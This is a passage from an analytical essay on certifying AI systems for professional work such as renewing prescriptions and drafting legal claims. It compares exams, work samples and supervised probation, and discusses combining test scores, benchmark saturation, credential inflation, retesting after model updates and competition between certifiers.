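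Doctors' organisations remain unconvinced. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned about only after the launch. It argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a physician was still approving every renewal. That reply is reasonable for the first stage but hardly addresses the later ones. The American College of Physicians (2026) objected that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, and asked for independent evidence on whether the system misses clinically significant problems. Utah has started an independent review and has not rushed to promote Doctronic, which was still in its first stage after seven months.

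### Supervised practice in law

Garfield AI, a law firm in England, helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. It uses a language model to write reminders, formal demands and court claims. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised the firm in 2025. The system may not propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it. The client has to approve each step, and named solicitors remain responsible for the work. Co-founder Philip Young said at the launch that he was checking every output and planned to check only samples later.

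A debt-recovery firm could switch from reading every document to reading a sample at different times for different kinds of document. A mistake in a polite reminder does little harm and the firm can apologise for it, so sampling could start early. A claim filed close to the legal deadline may leave no time to correct a mistake, so a lawyer should keep reading every such claim.

Small firms also have too few cases to establish a low error rate. A firm that drafts 20 claims a week would need almost three years to collect 3,000. A certifier can shorten this by pooling the records of every firm that uses the same version of an AI system with the same instructions and data sources. Fifty firms drafting 20 claims a week each could collect 3,000 cases in three weeks. Pooling isn't possible for human trainees, since each has a separate record.

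Oregon offers a model for judging the record. Since 2024, its law graduates have been able to qualify through supervised practice instead of the bar exam. They work for 675 hours under an experienced lawyer, lead client interviews and negotiations, and submit a portfolio with at least eight samples of legal writing. The state's bar examiners grade the portfolio, so the lawyer who supervises the daily work doesn't decide whether it is good enough. Doctronic's early results lacked this separation because the company's own physicians supplied the grades.

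Eight documents provide little evidence about rare errors. Even if all eight are sound, the candidate's rate of serious errors could be as high as 31%. Oregon can accept so small a sample because the candidate has already finished law school and worked beside a lawyer for months. An AI system has no such background, so a certifier should use independent graders, as Oregon does, but collect far more than eight documents.

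### Whether probation experiments on clients

Probation exposes patients and clients to risk so that someone else can learn whether a product works. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, complains that Utah's pilots replace a physician's continuous review with occasional review. The patients most likely to sign up may be those who cannot get an appointment, and the company will profit if the test succeeds.

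Defenders can answer that every doctor's first patients are in a similar position, but this is only partly convincing because a junior doctor works beside a senior one and has already completed years of exams and supervised practice. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

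Skipping probation would not protect anyone if the system went into use anyway, because its first unsupervised patients would then be the test, with nobody recording the results. Probation is justified when it replaces that uncontrolled test with a safer one, so the certifier must first learn everything it can from exams, work samples and silent running. Patients should know that an AI system is handling their request and be able to choose a person without losing their place in the queue. Doctronic's contract requires notice and consent and lets patients ask for a physician at any point, but that option is of little use to someone who would have to wait weeks to see a physician.

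The risk also depends on when the system starts to act alone. After 100 clean cases, the next 1,000 requests could plausibly include 30 serious errors. After 3,000 clean cases with careful reviewers, they could plausibly include 1. Keeping the system out also carries risk, since the clinic's own doctors make 2 serious errors per 1,000 requests.

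## Combining the three tests into one decision

By the end of probation, a certifier has an exam score, marked work samples and a record of supervised work for each AI system. These results overlap, because a system that is accurate about drug interactions will tend to do better on all three. A second test is useful only to the extent that it improves predictions of job performance based on the first. Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity.

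### What a second test adds

The highest validity that two tests can reach together follows from

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the validity coefficients of the two tests, r₁₂ is the correlation between them, and R is the validity of their best weighted combination. For people, the average validity is .40 for job knowledge tests and .33 for work samples. If the two correlate at .50, R is .43, and if they correlate at .20, R is .47. At a correlation of .825, R would stay at .40, so the work sample would add nothing.

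*Comparability of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs) and Written Tests* (Chang, Holbrook and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies that compared written and practical exams, nearly all in medicine. Of 40 correlations between total scores, 31 were below .40. With correlations this low, a practical exam could add information that a written exam misses. But the correlation would also be low if the practical exam were unreliable, and then it would add very little.

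Researchers can tell the difference by checking both exams against later work. Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, did this for about 27,500 doctors who took the British exam for general practice. Each standard deviation higher on the written test went with 46% lower odds of a later sanction by the regulator, but only 26% lower odds among doctors with the same score on the practical exam, in which actors play patients. The practical exam kept more of its predictive power, with 43% lower odds per standard deviation among doctors with the same written score. Many doctors had no practical score, so the researchers estimated the missing ones, but the complete records gave similar results.

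In contrast, a Canadian study that Chang and colleagues describe found that low written scores predicted poor care in later assessments by other doctors, and that adding the practical exam did not significantly improve the prediction. The outcome being predicted may explain the difference, since sanctions often concern conduct as well as medical knowledge.

### Combinations in hiring and in AI benchmarks

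Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of six common hiring methods used together: ability tests, structured interviews, integrity tests, questionnaires about past experience, conscientiousness tests and situational judgement tests, which ask what a candidate would do in a described situation. The combined validity was .61, compared with .42 for structured interviews alone. It was .66 under the older estimates, so the revision lowered it much less than it lowered the validity of some single methods. Leaving out the ability test now lowers the combined validity by .05, compared with .20 under the older estimates. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) likewise concludes that dropping ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity.

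Situational judgement tests have a validity of .26 on their own, but their best weight in the combination was slightly negative because the other methods already covered what was useful in them. None of the six methods is a job knowledge test, a work sample or a trial period, so the .61 is not an estimate of the combined validity of the certifier's three tests.

AI exams overlap even more. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed a public ranking of 4,576 models on six benchmarks. The six scores carried about as much information as 1.7 independent measurements, and two of the benchmarks correlated at .96. If two exams each had a validity of .40 and correlated that highly, using both would raise the validity only to .404. A weaker test of a different kind, such as the work sample above, would add more than a second exam.

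The overlap depends on which models are compared. Two other benchmarks in the ranking correlated at about .50 across all the models but at −.64 within a group of 188 models. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to differences in model size. A certifier should therefore measure overlap among systems that are realistic candidates for the job.

*Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) shows that adding a second test can also make predictions worse than the first test alone, if an employer gives both equal weight. Suppose an employer adds years of experience, with a validity of .07, to a job knowledge test with a validity of .40, and the two are uncorrelated. The best weights give a combined validity of .41, but equal weights give .33. A certifier rarely has enough systems to estimate the best weights, so it should leave weak tests out of the score.

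### One score or successive hurdles

A certifier can give every system every test and combine the results into one weighted score, or it can use the tests as successive hurdles and continue testing only the systems that pass each one. Hurdles are usually ordered from least to most expensive. *Selection Decisions*, a textbook chapter, compares them to a series of gates that keep employers from paying for expensive assessments of people who lack the basic requirements. A practical exam in medicine, for example, can cost more than $600 per student.

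*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), by Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, recommends a similar progression for AI. Evaluation starts with large automated tests, continues with targeted expert review, and often finishes with silent trials or pilots. Experts can also use the early results to decide what to examine. If a system does badly on exam questions about kidney disease, the certifier can include more patients with kidney disease in the work sample.

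Combining the tests into one weighted score usually selects better candidates than making them pass each test in turn, because a strong result on one test can make up for an unlucky result on another. *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions* (Ock and Oswald, 2018) found in simulations that the single score also gave better overall value in most conditions. But which method gives better value depends on the price of the tests. *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* works through a case with 500 applicants for 100 jobs. Giving every applicant all the tests costs $1,000 per person. Testing in stages costs $100 per person for all 500, plus $900 per person for the 125 who pass the first stage. The single score selects slightly better workers, worth about $100,000 more to the employer, but the testing costs $337,500 more.

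The method of combining tests often makes little difference to the quality of the candidates selected. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for such calculations, gives an example in which half of all candidates would succeed in the job. Two tests with validities of .40 and .35 correlate at .30, and the employer accepts anyone who scores in the top half on both. About 30% of candidates qualify, and 71% of those succeed. Choosing the same number by the best weighted score would give about 72%, and choosing them by the first test alone about 69%, so most of the improvement over 50% comes from accepting only 30% of candidates.

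Hurdles make sense for AI systems because marking work samples and supervising real work cost much more than an exam. A system that narrowly fails the exam can take another with new questions the same day, which makes it less likely to be rejected through bad luck. The limit on serious errors should be a hurdle at every stage.

### A hundred candidates

Suppose 100 AI systems are candidates for certification to renew prescriptions, and 30 are fit for the job. All the figures here are invented. The exam passes 95% of the fit systems and 70% of the unfit ones. The work sample passes 90% of the fit and 30% of the unfit, and probation passes 95% of the fit and 10% of the unfit.

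| Stage | Fit systems left | Unfit systems left | Share fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| After the exam | 28.5 | 49 | 37% |
| After the work sample | 25.7 | 14.7 | 64% |
| After probation | 24.4 | 1.5 | 94% |

Passing a test multiplies the odds that a system is fit by the ratio of the pass rate for fit systems to the pass rate for unfit ones. This ratio is .95/.70, or about 1.4, for the exam, 3 for the work sample, and 9.5 for probation. The order of the tests doesn't change the final 94%, but it greatly affects the cost and who bears the risk. With the exam first, experts don't have to mark the work of 22 or 23 systems. The work sample then keeps about 34 unfit systems from reaching probation, where they might have harmed patients.

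The 94% figure depends on the tests making their mistakes independently. Suppose that 7 of the 70 unfit systems never ask about medicines that patients buy without a prescription. The exam questions list every medicine, the work-sample files include none bought over the counter, and the pharmacists who supervise probation check decisions against the same incomplete records, so these 7 systems pass all three tests. Probation catches the other 63. Measured separately on all 70 unfit systems, the tests still pass 70%, 30% and 10%, the same as before. But the number of unfit systems that are certified rises from 1 or 2 to 7, and the share of certified systems that are fit falls to 78%.

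The certifier needs evidence that doesn't share the weaknesses of the existing records, and could get it by telephoning a sample of patients, using files from another clinic or checking later hospital admissions. A fourth test built from the same records would not help.

The three results may describe different things. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that an exam may test a bare model, a later study the product built on it, and another study the work after a person has corrected it. Each study can be sound without supporting the next. Sellers of legal research tools claimed that their products would not invent anything because they looked up real documents, but a later study found invented or false material in the answers to more than 17% of queries. The calculation above is valid only if all three tests examine the same version of the complete system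 doing the same job.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

Whether 64% or 94% is good enough depends on what happens if the certifier is wrong. The clinic's own doctors make 80 serious errors a year on its 40,000 renewals. Suppose a fit system would make 20 and an unfit one 200. A false pass, the certification of an unfit system, then adds 120 serious errors a year, and rejecting a fit system forgoes the chance to prevent 60. Approval does more good than harm if the probability that the system is fit exceeds

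F / (F + R),

where F is the cost of a false pass and R is the cost of rejecting a fit system. Here that is 120/180, or 67%. A system that has passed the exam and the work sample falls just short, at 64%.

This calculation leaves out patients who get no renewal. If 40 patients a year come to serious harm because they wait too long for a doctor, and any AI system would prevent this, F falls to 80, R rises to 100, and the threshold drops to 44%. Similarly, a small business with an unpaid debt may be unable to afford a lawyer, so rejecting a fit drafting system could leave it with no claim. But a clinic whose pharmacists already make only 20 serious errors a year gains no safety from a fit system. If its patients do not have to wait, it has no safety reason to approve any of these systems.

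How long a false pass goes unnoticed also matters. According to *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody, 2021), the organisation behind the US clinical skills exam argued that removing doctors from practice costs far more than keeping them out. An AI system is easier to remove than a doctor, unless the clinic has already let go of the staff who used to do the work.

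Testing can still be worthwhile after a system passes the threshold. When the patients who wait are included, approving 100 systems at 64% would mean about 36 false passes, each causing 80 serious errors a year. Probation would stop nine-tenths of these false passes and reject about 3 fit systems. On balance, it would prevent about 23 serious errors a year for each system tested, which would justify a good deal of supervision.

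*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) applies the same reasoning to scientific decisions. For one set of decisions about materials, an extra measurement was worth making if it cost less than about 21% of the cost of a wrong decision. For another set, about toxic chemicals, the limit was about 1.2%, so no fixed amount of testing is right for every job.

### The share of candidates that are fit

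In 1939 Taylor and Russell published tables showing that the success of a hiring test depends on its validity, the share of applicants the employer accepts, and the share who would have succeeded without any test. If half the applicants would succeed, and an employer takes the top 20% on a test with a validity of .35, about 70% of those hired will succeed.

The same reasoning applies to the three tests in the invented case, with their pass rates unchanged:

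| Share fit before testing | After the exam | After the work sample | After probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 31% | 81% |
| 30% | 37% | 64% | 94% |
| 60% | 67% | 86% | 98% |

The exam alone gives a better result in the strongest pool than the exam and work sample together give in the middle pool. In the weakest pool, nearly a fifth of the systems that pass all three tests are unfit. A certifier cannot observe the share of fit systems in a pool before testing, but it can estimate a range from earlier rounds and check whether its decision would change within that range. It could also improve the pool by charging developers a fee or requiring them to submit their own test results first.

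A test finds little when nearly all the candidates are good. *The United States Medical Licensing Exam Step 2 Clinical Skills Examination* gives first-attempt pass rates of 94% for graduates of American and Canadian medical schools and 73% for graduates of other schools. Tsichlis and colleagues report 2020 fees of $1,300 and $1,600 for the two groups. At those fees, the groups paid about $21,700 and $5,900 per failure. Most American students who failed the exam passed on their next attempt without further preparation, and finding one who failed more than once cost more than $1.1 million. The exam's organisers ended it permanently in 2021. These costs probably understate the exam's value, because it also led schools to teach practical skills better.

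### When a certifier can skip a test

| | Exam | Work sample | Probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, since software does most of the marking | High, since experts mark the work | Usually highest, since people check real decisions |
| Speed | Hours | Weeks | Weeks for common requests, years for rare ones |
| What it detects | Missing knowledge and guessing | Failure to find facts, notice problems or hand cases over | Trouble with real clients, records and staff |
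| What it misses | Whether the system uses its knowledge at work | Situations that nobody put in the files | Rare errors and those that reviewers overlook |
| Risk to clients | None | None, if the files are kept private | None in silent running, then more as supervision decreases |

The exam is the easiest test to drop. In the invented case, leaving it out would lower the final share of fit systems only from 94% to 92%. If there are few candidates, the certifier can go straight to the work sample, provided it covers the rarely needed facts that are dangerous to get wrong and that an exam would have tested.

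A certifier can also skip an exam if it can predict the result from the results of other exams. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that many benchmark scores are predictable, but cautions that this does not make the benchmarks unnecessary. A prediction describes what similar models usually do, and the certifier needs to know whether this system is an exception. Predicted scores are good enough for rejecting weak systems early, but not for passing a system on a dangerous task.

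Skipping the work sample makes sense if requests are common, mistakes do little harm and silent running can quickly supply enough real cases. For more dangerous work, the certifier needs a work sample because it can deliberately include rare cases. Without the work sample, the final share of fit systems in the invented case would be 85%, and 49 unfit systems would enter probation instead of about 15.

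A certifier should require probation, however high the system's exam score, unless someone else has already done it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes a shared database of trials, so that a hospital could look up what others have tested. Before relying on such a record, a certifier should check that it is recent and covers the same version of the system, similar clients, the same working conditions and the same definition of a serious error. If the record fails any of these checks, the certifier needs at least a period of silent running.

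## Keeping a certificate meaningful as more systems pass

A certifier has to keep revising its tests, because developers will study them and AI systems will improve. Qualifications for people often lose value as more candidates hold them, and employers respond by demanding higher ones, a process called credential inflation. Some of its causes also apply to AI systems, but a certificate that a system is safe enough for a job should lose less value than a diploma when it becomes common.

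### How a credential stops separating candidates

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained how a qualification can help an employer even if candidates learn nothing useful while earning it. In his example, some applicants produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Each unit of education costs 1 for the less productive group and ½ for the more productive group. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

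Qualifying raises a person's pay by 1. Meeting a requirement of y* costs less productive applicants y* and more productive applicants y*/2. The less productive applicants therefore stay out if y* is above 1, and the more productive ones qualify if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly, but a requirement of 1.9 does this no better than 1.1 and costs the productive group more.

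Now suppose the groups are the same size, the requirement is 1.5 units, and education becomes four times cheaper for everyone. A less productive applicant can now qualify for 0.375, so everyone does. The employer finds that qualified workers produce 1.5 on average and cuts their pay to 1.5. Qualifying still raises pay by 0.5, which is more than it costs, so everyone keeps earning a qualification that gives the employer no information. To separate the groups again, the employer has to require between 4 and 8 units. At 6 units, the more productive workers spend 0.75, the same as before education became cheaper, and the employer knows no more than it did then.

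An education requirement can separate the groups only if education costs them different amounts. Likewise, an AI exam can't separate fit systems from unfit ones if developers can train both to pass at the same cost, and raising the pass mark would not help.

The British sociologist Ronald Dore described the effects on whole countries in *The Diploma Disease* (1976), drawing on Japan and Sri Lanka among others. He argued that in countries that modernise later, employers rely more on certificates to fill jobs, requirements rise faster and schools focus more on exams (Lewin, Little and Wolf, 2019, *The diploma disease is becoming a pandemic*). It makes sense for each student to collect another certificate, but the country wastes money and its education gets worse. In *The Diploma Disease Revisited* (1980), Dore added that the most serious problems come from using general school exams to screen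 for ability, and that credentials relevant to the job do less harm. This is another reason for a certifier to test a narrow job.

In *The Credential Society*, Collins (1979) argued that people learn most job skills at work and that credentials serve as a kind of currency, so the "credential price" of a job rises as more people earn credentials. His preferred remedy was to ban employers from requiring formal credentials. Such a ban is hard to accept in medicine, where Norcini and colleagues found fewer deaths among the patients of doctors with higher exam scores. Collins also warned that schools which make credentials easy to get add to the inflation and undermine themselves, and certifiers of AI systems face the same risk.

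### Whether rising requirements reflect harder work

Employers often raise requirements without checking whether the job needs them. *Employers and Qualifications* (Oxenham, 1980) reported on 70 employers in three countries, none of which had systematically investigated why a job required a particular qualification. Nearly all admitted that the minimum qualification had risen for many office jobs, and they explained this by the supply of educated applicants, not by the work.

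*Dismissed by Degrees* (Fuller and Raman, 2017) found that 67% of US advertisements for production supervisors in 2015 asked for a college degree, while only 16% of working supervisors had one. Part of that gap may exist because firms hired many of those supervisors decades ago, when fewer people had degrees. Fuller and Raman also surveyed 600 business and personnel managers and attributed some of the increase in degree requirements to real changes in the jobs, such as greater use of technology.

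Hershbein and Kahn (2016) argue in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* that the work itself changed. Skill requirements rose most in the American cities hit hardest by the 2007–2009 recession, and the increases lasted until at least the end of 2015. More capital investment accompanied them, which suggests that firms had reorganised their work around new technology and needed more skilled people to run it.

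*Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2020) estimated that having more unemployed people to choose from accounted for 18% to 25% of the increase in requirements between 2007 and 2010. To separate this from changes in the work, the economists used military withdrawals, which sent extra workers into some local labour markets for unrelated reasons. Their earlier paper, *Downskilling* (2016), found that much of the increase reversed when workers became scarce again. The two groups of researchers disagree about how much of the rise lasted, but both explanations are probably partly right, and the supply of workers leaves most of the early increase unexplained.

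Requirements are also hard to undo. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024) followed about 11,300 roles at large American firms that had stopped asking for a degree. The share of new hires without a degree rose by only 3.5 percentage points, and about 45% of the firms made no meaningful change in whom they hired. Across the economy, the policy affected fewer than 1 in 700 hires in 2023. A certifier should therefore be careful about raising a requirement, since buyers may still insist on it after the certifier drops it.

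### How medical benchmarks became harder

AI benchmarks can go through a similar cycle in a year or two. A company advertises a good score, its competitors train their models to match it, most new models do well, and buyers ask for a harder test. The medical benchmarks of the past few years show most of these steps:

| Benchmark | Task | Leading result |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 96% for a model released in 2024 |
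| HealthBench (2025) | Reply in a conversation about health | Above physicians' own answers at launch |
| HealthBench Professional (April 2026) | Reply to a clinician | 59.0 at launch, against 43.7 for physicians |
| HealthAgentBench (2026) | Carry out clinical tasks with records and scans | 57.3% |

OpenAI built HealthBench from 5,000 conversations, with scoring rubrics written by physicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, two OpenAI models outscored physicians when the benchmark appeared. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) found that by February 2026 HealthBench no longer separated the leading models well and a harder version, HealthBench Hard, had largely replaced it.

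Two months later, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product for doctors that had the top score on the benchmark. OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations with clinicians (*MDIA*, 2026). About a week after the release, a competitor, Corti, was advertising a better result under the title *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench*. OpenAI also cites the benchmark in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, its announcement of a model released in May.

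*HealthAgentBench* (2026) moved from conversations to longer tasks, such as interpreting scans and checking records for errors. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result. The older benchmark, HealthBench Professional, remains in use. *InclusionMed* (2026) included it in its tests in November, along with PhysicianBench, which has 100 cases based on health records.

The lower scores in the later rows reflect harder tests, not worse models. The advertising and the replacements are public, but outsiders cannot see how far the companies trained their models for these tests. The same has happened with general benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score on it. It also cautions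 that a developer may leave out a benchmark because of its cost or the impression it would make.

### Telling improvement from training to the test

A rising score can mean that systems have become better at the job, that developers have trained them to the test, or both. To find out, a certifier can compare the public exam with two other measures: new questions that no developer has seen, and the rate of serious errors in real work. Suppose three new versions of the clinic's prescription system all raise their score on the public exam from 80% to 95%:

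| Version | Score on new questions | Serious errors per 1,000 requests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% to 94% | 4 to 1 | It has become better at the job |
| B | 80% to 82% | 4 to 4 | It has learned the public questions |
| C | 80% to 94% | 4 to 4 | It has become better at exams of this kind |

Version B is the easiest to detect. Version C could pass any number of secret exams, because its developer taught it what the examiners reward and neglected whatever they leave out. Only a check against a large enough sample of real work would reveal the problem.

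Some training to the test is harmless or even useful. A developer that trains its system on thousands of realistic patient files is preparing it for a work-sample test, and the system will probably get better at the job too. Such a test meets Spence's condition for a useful signal, because it is easier to pass with a good system than with a bad one. A test that rewards long answers does not meet this condition, because any system can learn to write more. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts its scores for length.

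The gain from ChatGPT for Clinicians is harder to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the underlying model, GPT-5.4, scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 within the product. The product's tools and instructions may make the model more useful to doctors, or they may suit the benchmark, which OpenAI also designed. An outside group could help settle this by testing the model with and without the product on new cases from hospitals that had no part in developing the product or the benchmark.

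### What a saturated exam can still do

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest that any model reaches. Suppose five systems take an exam with 400 questions, and the best gets 98% right and the fifth 97%. The standard error of the difference is

√(.98 × .02 / 400 + .97 × .03 / 400) ≈ .011,

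or 1.1 percentage points. The two scores would have to differ by about 2.2 points before a certifier could be reasonably confident that one system was better. This is so even if the exam measures exactly the right knowledge. Any correlation between the scores and job performance would also shrink, much as it does when range restriction leaves only employees with similar test scores.

Akhtar and colleagues divide the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by its standard error to get R, then calculate a saturation index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap disappears. They found that 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. The exact count depends on their debatable choice to treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n, which keeps very large benchmarks from dominating the results but makes every score look less certain.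 By this method, the index for the five best general models on HealthBench Professional, which scored between 43.8 and 48.1, is about .92, or "very high". With all 525 tasks counted, it is about .14, or "low". The choice hardly changes how the 60 benchmarks rank by saturation.

A saturated exam can still set a minimum standard. If the pass mark in the example is 90%, the system that scored 97% is clearly above it, since its margin of error is less than 2 points. Akhtar and colleagues note that if a saturated benchmark was valid, the task it measures can count as solved. New systems would rarely fail the exam, but it could still catch an update that made a system worse at something the old version could do.

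A certificate that an AI system is safe stays useful when many systems pass. A patient who needs a prescription wants to know that the system is safe, whether two systems have passed or 50. Electrical safety marks work the same way, since people do not trust a plug less because every other plug in the shop has passed the test. Diplomas differ because much of their value comes from scarcity. An employer with one vacancy and 100 applicants wants to know who is best, and a degree that all of them hold does not help the employer choose.

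Clinics will still want to choose among certified systems. To help them, the certifier can publish each system's rate of serious errors and the share of cases it hands over, with margins of error, and leave the pass mark unchanged. Raising the pass mark whenever too many systems pass turns a safety standard into a ranking and may deprive patients of systems that are good enough.

### Remedies and their costs

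| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secret questions, replaced regularly | Learning the questions | Writing and checking new ones |
| Fresh cases from practice | Learning an outdated or artificial test | Experts' time and patients' privacy |
| A fixed limit on serious errors | Passing or failing because of how others did | Thousands of checked decisions |
| Expiry dates | Reliance on old evidence | Repeated fees and possible gaps in service |
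| Retests after updates | Certifying a system that no longer exists | Delayed improvements |
| A public record of withdrawn certificates | Taking a rejected system to another buyer | Legal disputes and fewer voluntary reports of faults |

Keeping test questions secret is harder with AI than with people. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the certifier has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them. The certifier can use each set of questions once or require a copy of the system that runs where the developer cannot see the questions. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping questions private did little to delay saturation, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private. A test with secret questions will also saturate if systems really improve.

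A new set of questions may be easier or harder than the last. Examiners can't retest a person in the same state as last year, so they usually deal with this by repeating some old questions, which then become better known. An AI certifier can give the new set to the old certified version, if the developer has kept it, and see how its score changes.

Each new set of cases needs its own marking, which takes expert time. If two pharmacists each spend five minutes per case on 400 new cases every quarter, they need about 267 hours a year between them. Yan and colleagues avoid most of this work in LiveMedBench by having AI models write the marking rubrics from physicians' replies. Two physicians checked 292 of the 16,702 marking criteria, drawn from a sample of 50 cases. Checking a sample is reasonable for a research benchmark, but a certifier should have experts check every criterion that could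 decide whether a dangerous system passes.

Fresh cases should also be typical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* describes safety tests that the company built around cases its existing models handled badly, because earlier tests had become relatively saturated. Such tests can show progress, but OpenAI warns that their error rates do not represent ordinary use. A certifier that adds difficult cases has to correct for them, as in the work sample.

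Bressman and colleagues include several of these remedies in their proposal to license AI in medicine, which Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* sets out in a table. Each AI system would be tested on updated benchmarks every year, a board could suspend or revoke its licence, and a public database would list disciplined models with plans for correcting them. The database should also name the model underlying each system, because a fault that one clinic discovers may affect other products built on the same model.

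An annual test alone would be too slow to catch model updates. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, so a product that always used the latest model could change several times before its certificate expired. Expiry dates are more useful for catching changes outside the system, such as new drugs, new guidelines or different patients.

### Which changes require which tests

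After a change, the system should go back to the first test whose result the change could alter, and then repeat the later ones:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Hosting, price or screen layout | None, if a comparison on past files finds no difference |
| Data source or tool | Work sample, then silent running |
| Instructions, reasoning effort or other settings | Exam and work sample, then silent running |
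| Model, including further training of the same one | Exam and work sample, then probation from the beginning |
| New medicines, client groups or powers | Every test, for the added work |
| New guideline or law, with the system unchanged | Exam questions and work-sample cases on that subject |

A new data source cannot change the knowledge stored in the model, so the exam can stay the same. New instructions, however, can have a large effect. On HealthBench Professional, putting GPT-5.4 into the clinicians' product raised its score by 10.9 points, while only 4.3 points separated the first- and fifth-ranked general models.

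Developers have a reason to describe every change as minor, so the certifier should decide which row applies and treat any change it cannot classify as a new model. It can check a change by running the old and new versions on the same 3,000 past files and having experts read only the decisions that differ. If 40 differ, two pharmacists can review them in about seven hours, compared with 500 hours for all 3,000. The certifier should also run the old version twice, because some decisions may differ by chance. If the old and new versions differ no more than the two runs of the old version do, and none of the differences is a serious error, the certifier could reasonably skip silent running after a small change in wording.

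A full retest requires about four weeks of silent running for the clinic to collect 3,000 cases, so if its supplier changed the model every month, the system would never finish testing. The clinic should keep using the certified version while the new one runs silently, so the developer has to keep the old version available. An urgent safety fix cannot wait that long, but the clinic can install it at once if a person approves every decision until the tests are complete.

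### Competition between certifiers

Developers can undermine a careful retesting rule if they can choose a certifier that does not apply it. Suppose one certifier requires an exam and a work sample, and another also requires probation. In the earlier example with 100 candidates, 64% of the systems that passed the first two tests were fit for the job, compared with 94% of those that passed all three. If buyers cannot tell the two certificates apart and each certifier approves the same number of systems, about 79% of certified systems will be fit. The stricter certifier's customers pay for probation but gain no extra trust, so they have a reason to leave. Developers of unfit systems have an even stronger reason to prefer the lenient certifier.

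Competition can also be useful. A new certifier may find a cheaper way to test, or notice a fault that an established one has missed for years. Buyers who would have to pay for serious errors have a reason to look for strict certifiers, but they need a way to compare them. Each certifier should therefore publish its tests, its pass rate and the later error rates of the systems it has certified. An independent body could also retest a random sample of the systems each certifier has passed. A high rate of serious errors after certification would be a clear warning of low standards, whereas a high pass rate may just mean that the candidates are good.

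The opposite danger is that requirements rise to keep newcomers out. Collins described skilled trades, contractors and estate agents who kept introducing more restrictive licences, usually based on their own training programmes. Established AI companies could similarly ask for 10,000 supervised cases when 3,000 would be enough. A company that already serves 50 clinics could collect the extra cases in days, while a new one with a single clinic would need about two more months. Changing the benchmark can also unintentionally put newcomers at a disadvantage. Indian developers get their strongest results on MMLU and an older mathematics test, which leading companies have stopped reporting.

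Anyone who proposes a higher requirement should therefore have to show that it would prevent harm. Suppose a certifier wants to raise the pass mark on its exam from 90% to 95%. It can compare the serious errors made at work by systems that scored between those marks with those made by systems that scored above 95%. If the lower group makes 0.8 serious errors per 1,000 requests and the higher group makes 0.3, patients could benefit from the change, though some may wait longer for a renewal. If both groups make 0.8, the new pass mark would only reduce the number of competitors.

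## Who should issue the certificate and what it should permit

Professions and developers, as well as established AI companies, have an interest in where the pass mark is set. A profession that fears competition from AI may want one that no system can reach, and a developer in a hurry may want hardly any test. The certifying body will face pressure from all of them, so its independence matters as much as its tests.

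In the United States, the states have done most of the lawmaking. Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). State legislators were considering more than 250 bills that affect AI, according to an interview with two researchers published by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. The laws in force differ widely. Texas lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis or treatment if they personally review its output before each clinical decision, as JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules* explains. Utah's pilots are meant to end that kind of review for some prescriptions.

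### Proposals modelled on medical training

In *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024), David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel, two former federal health technology officials, proposed that regulators treat clinical AI more like a clinician than a medical device. They suggested that the AI should pass tests, practise under supervision and be reassessed regularly.

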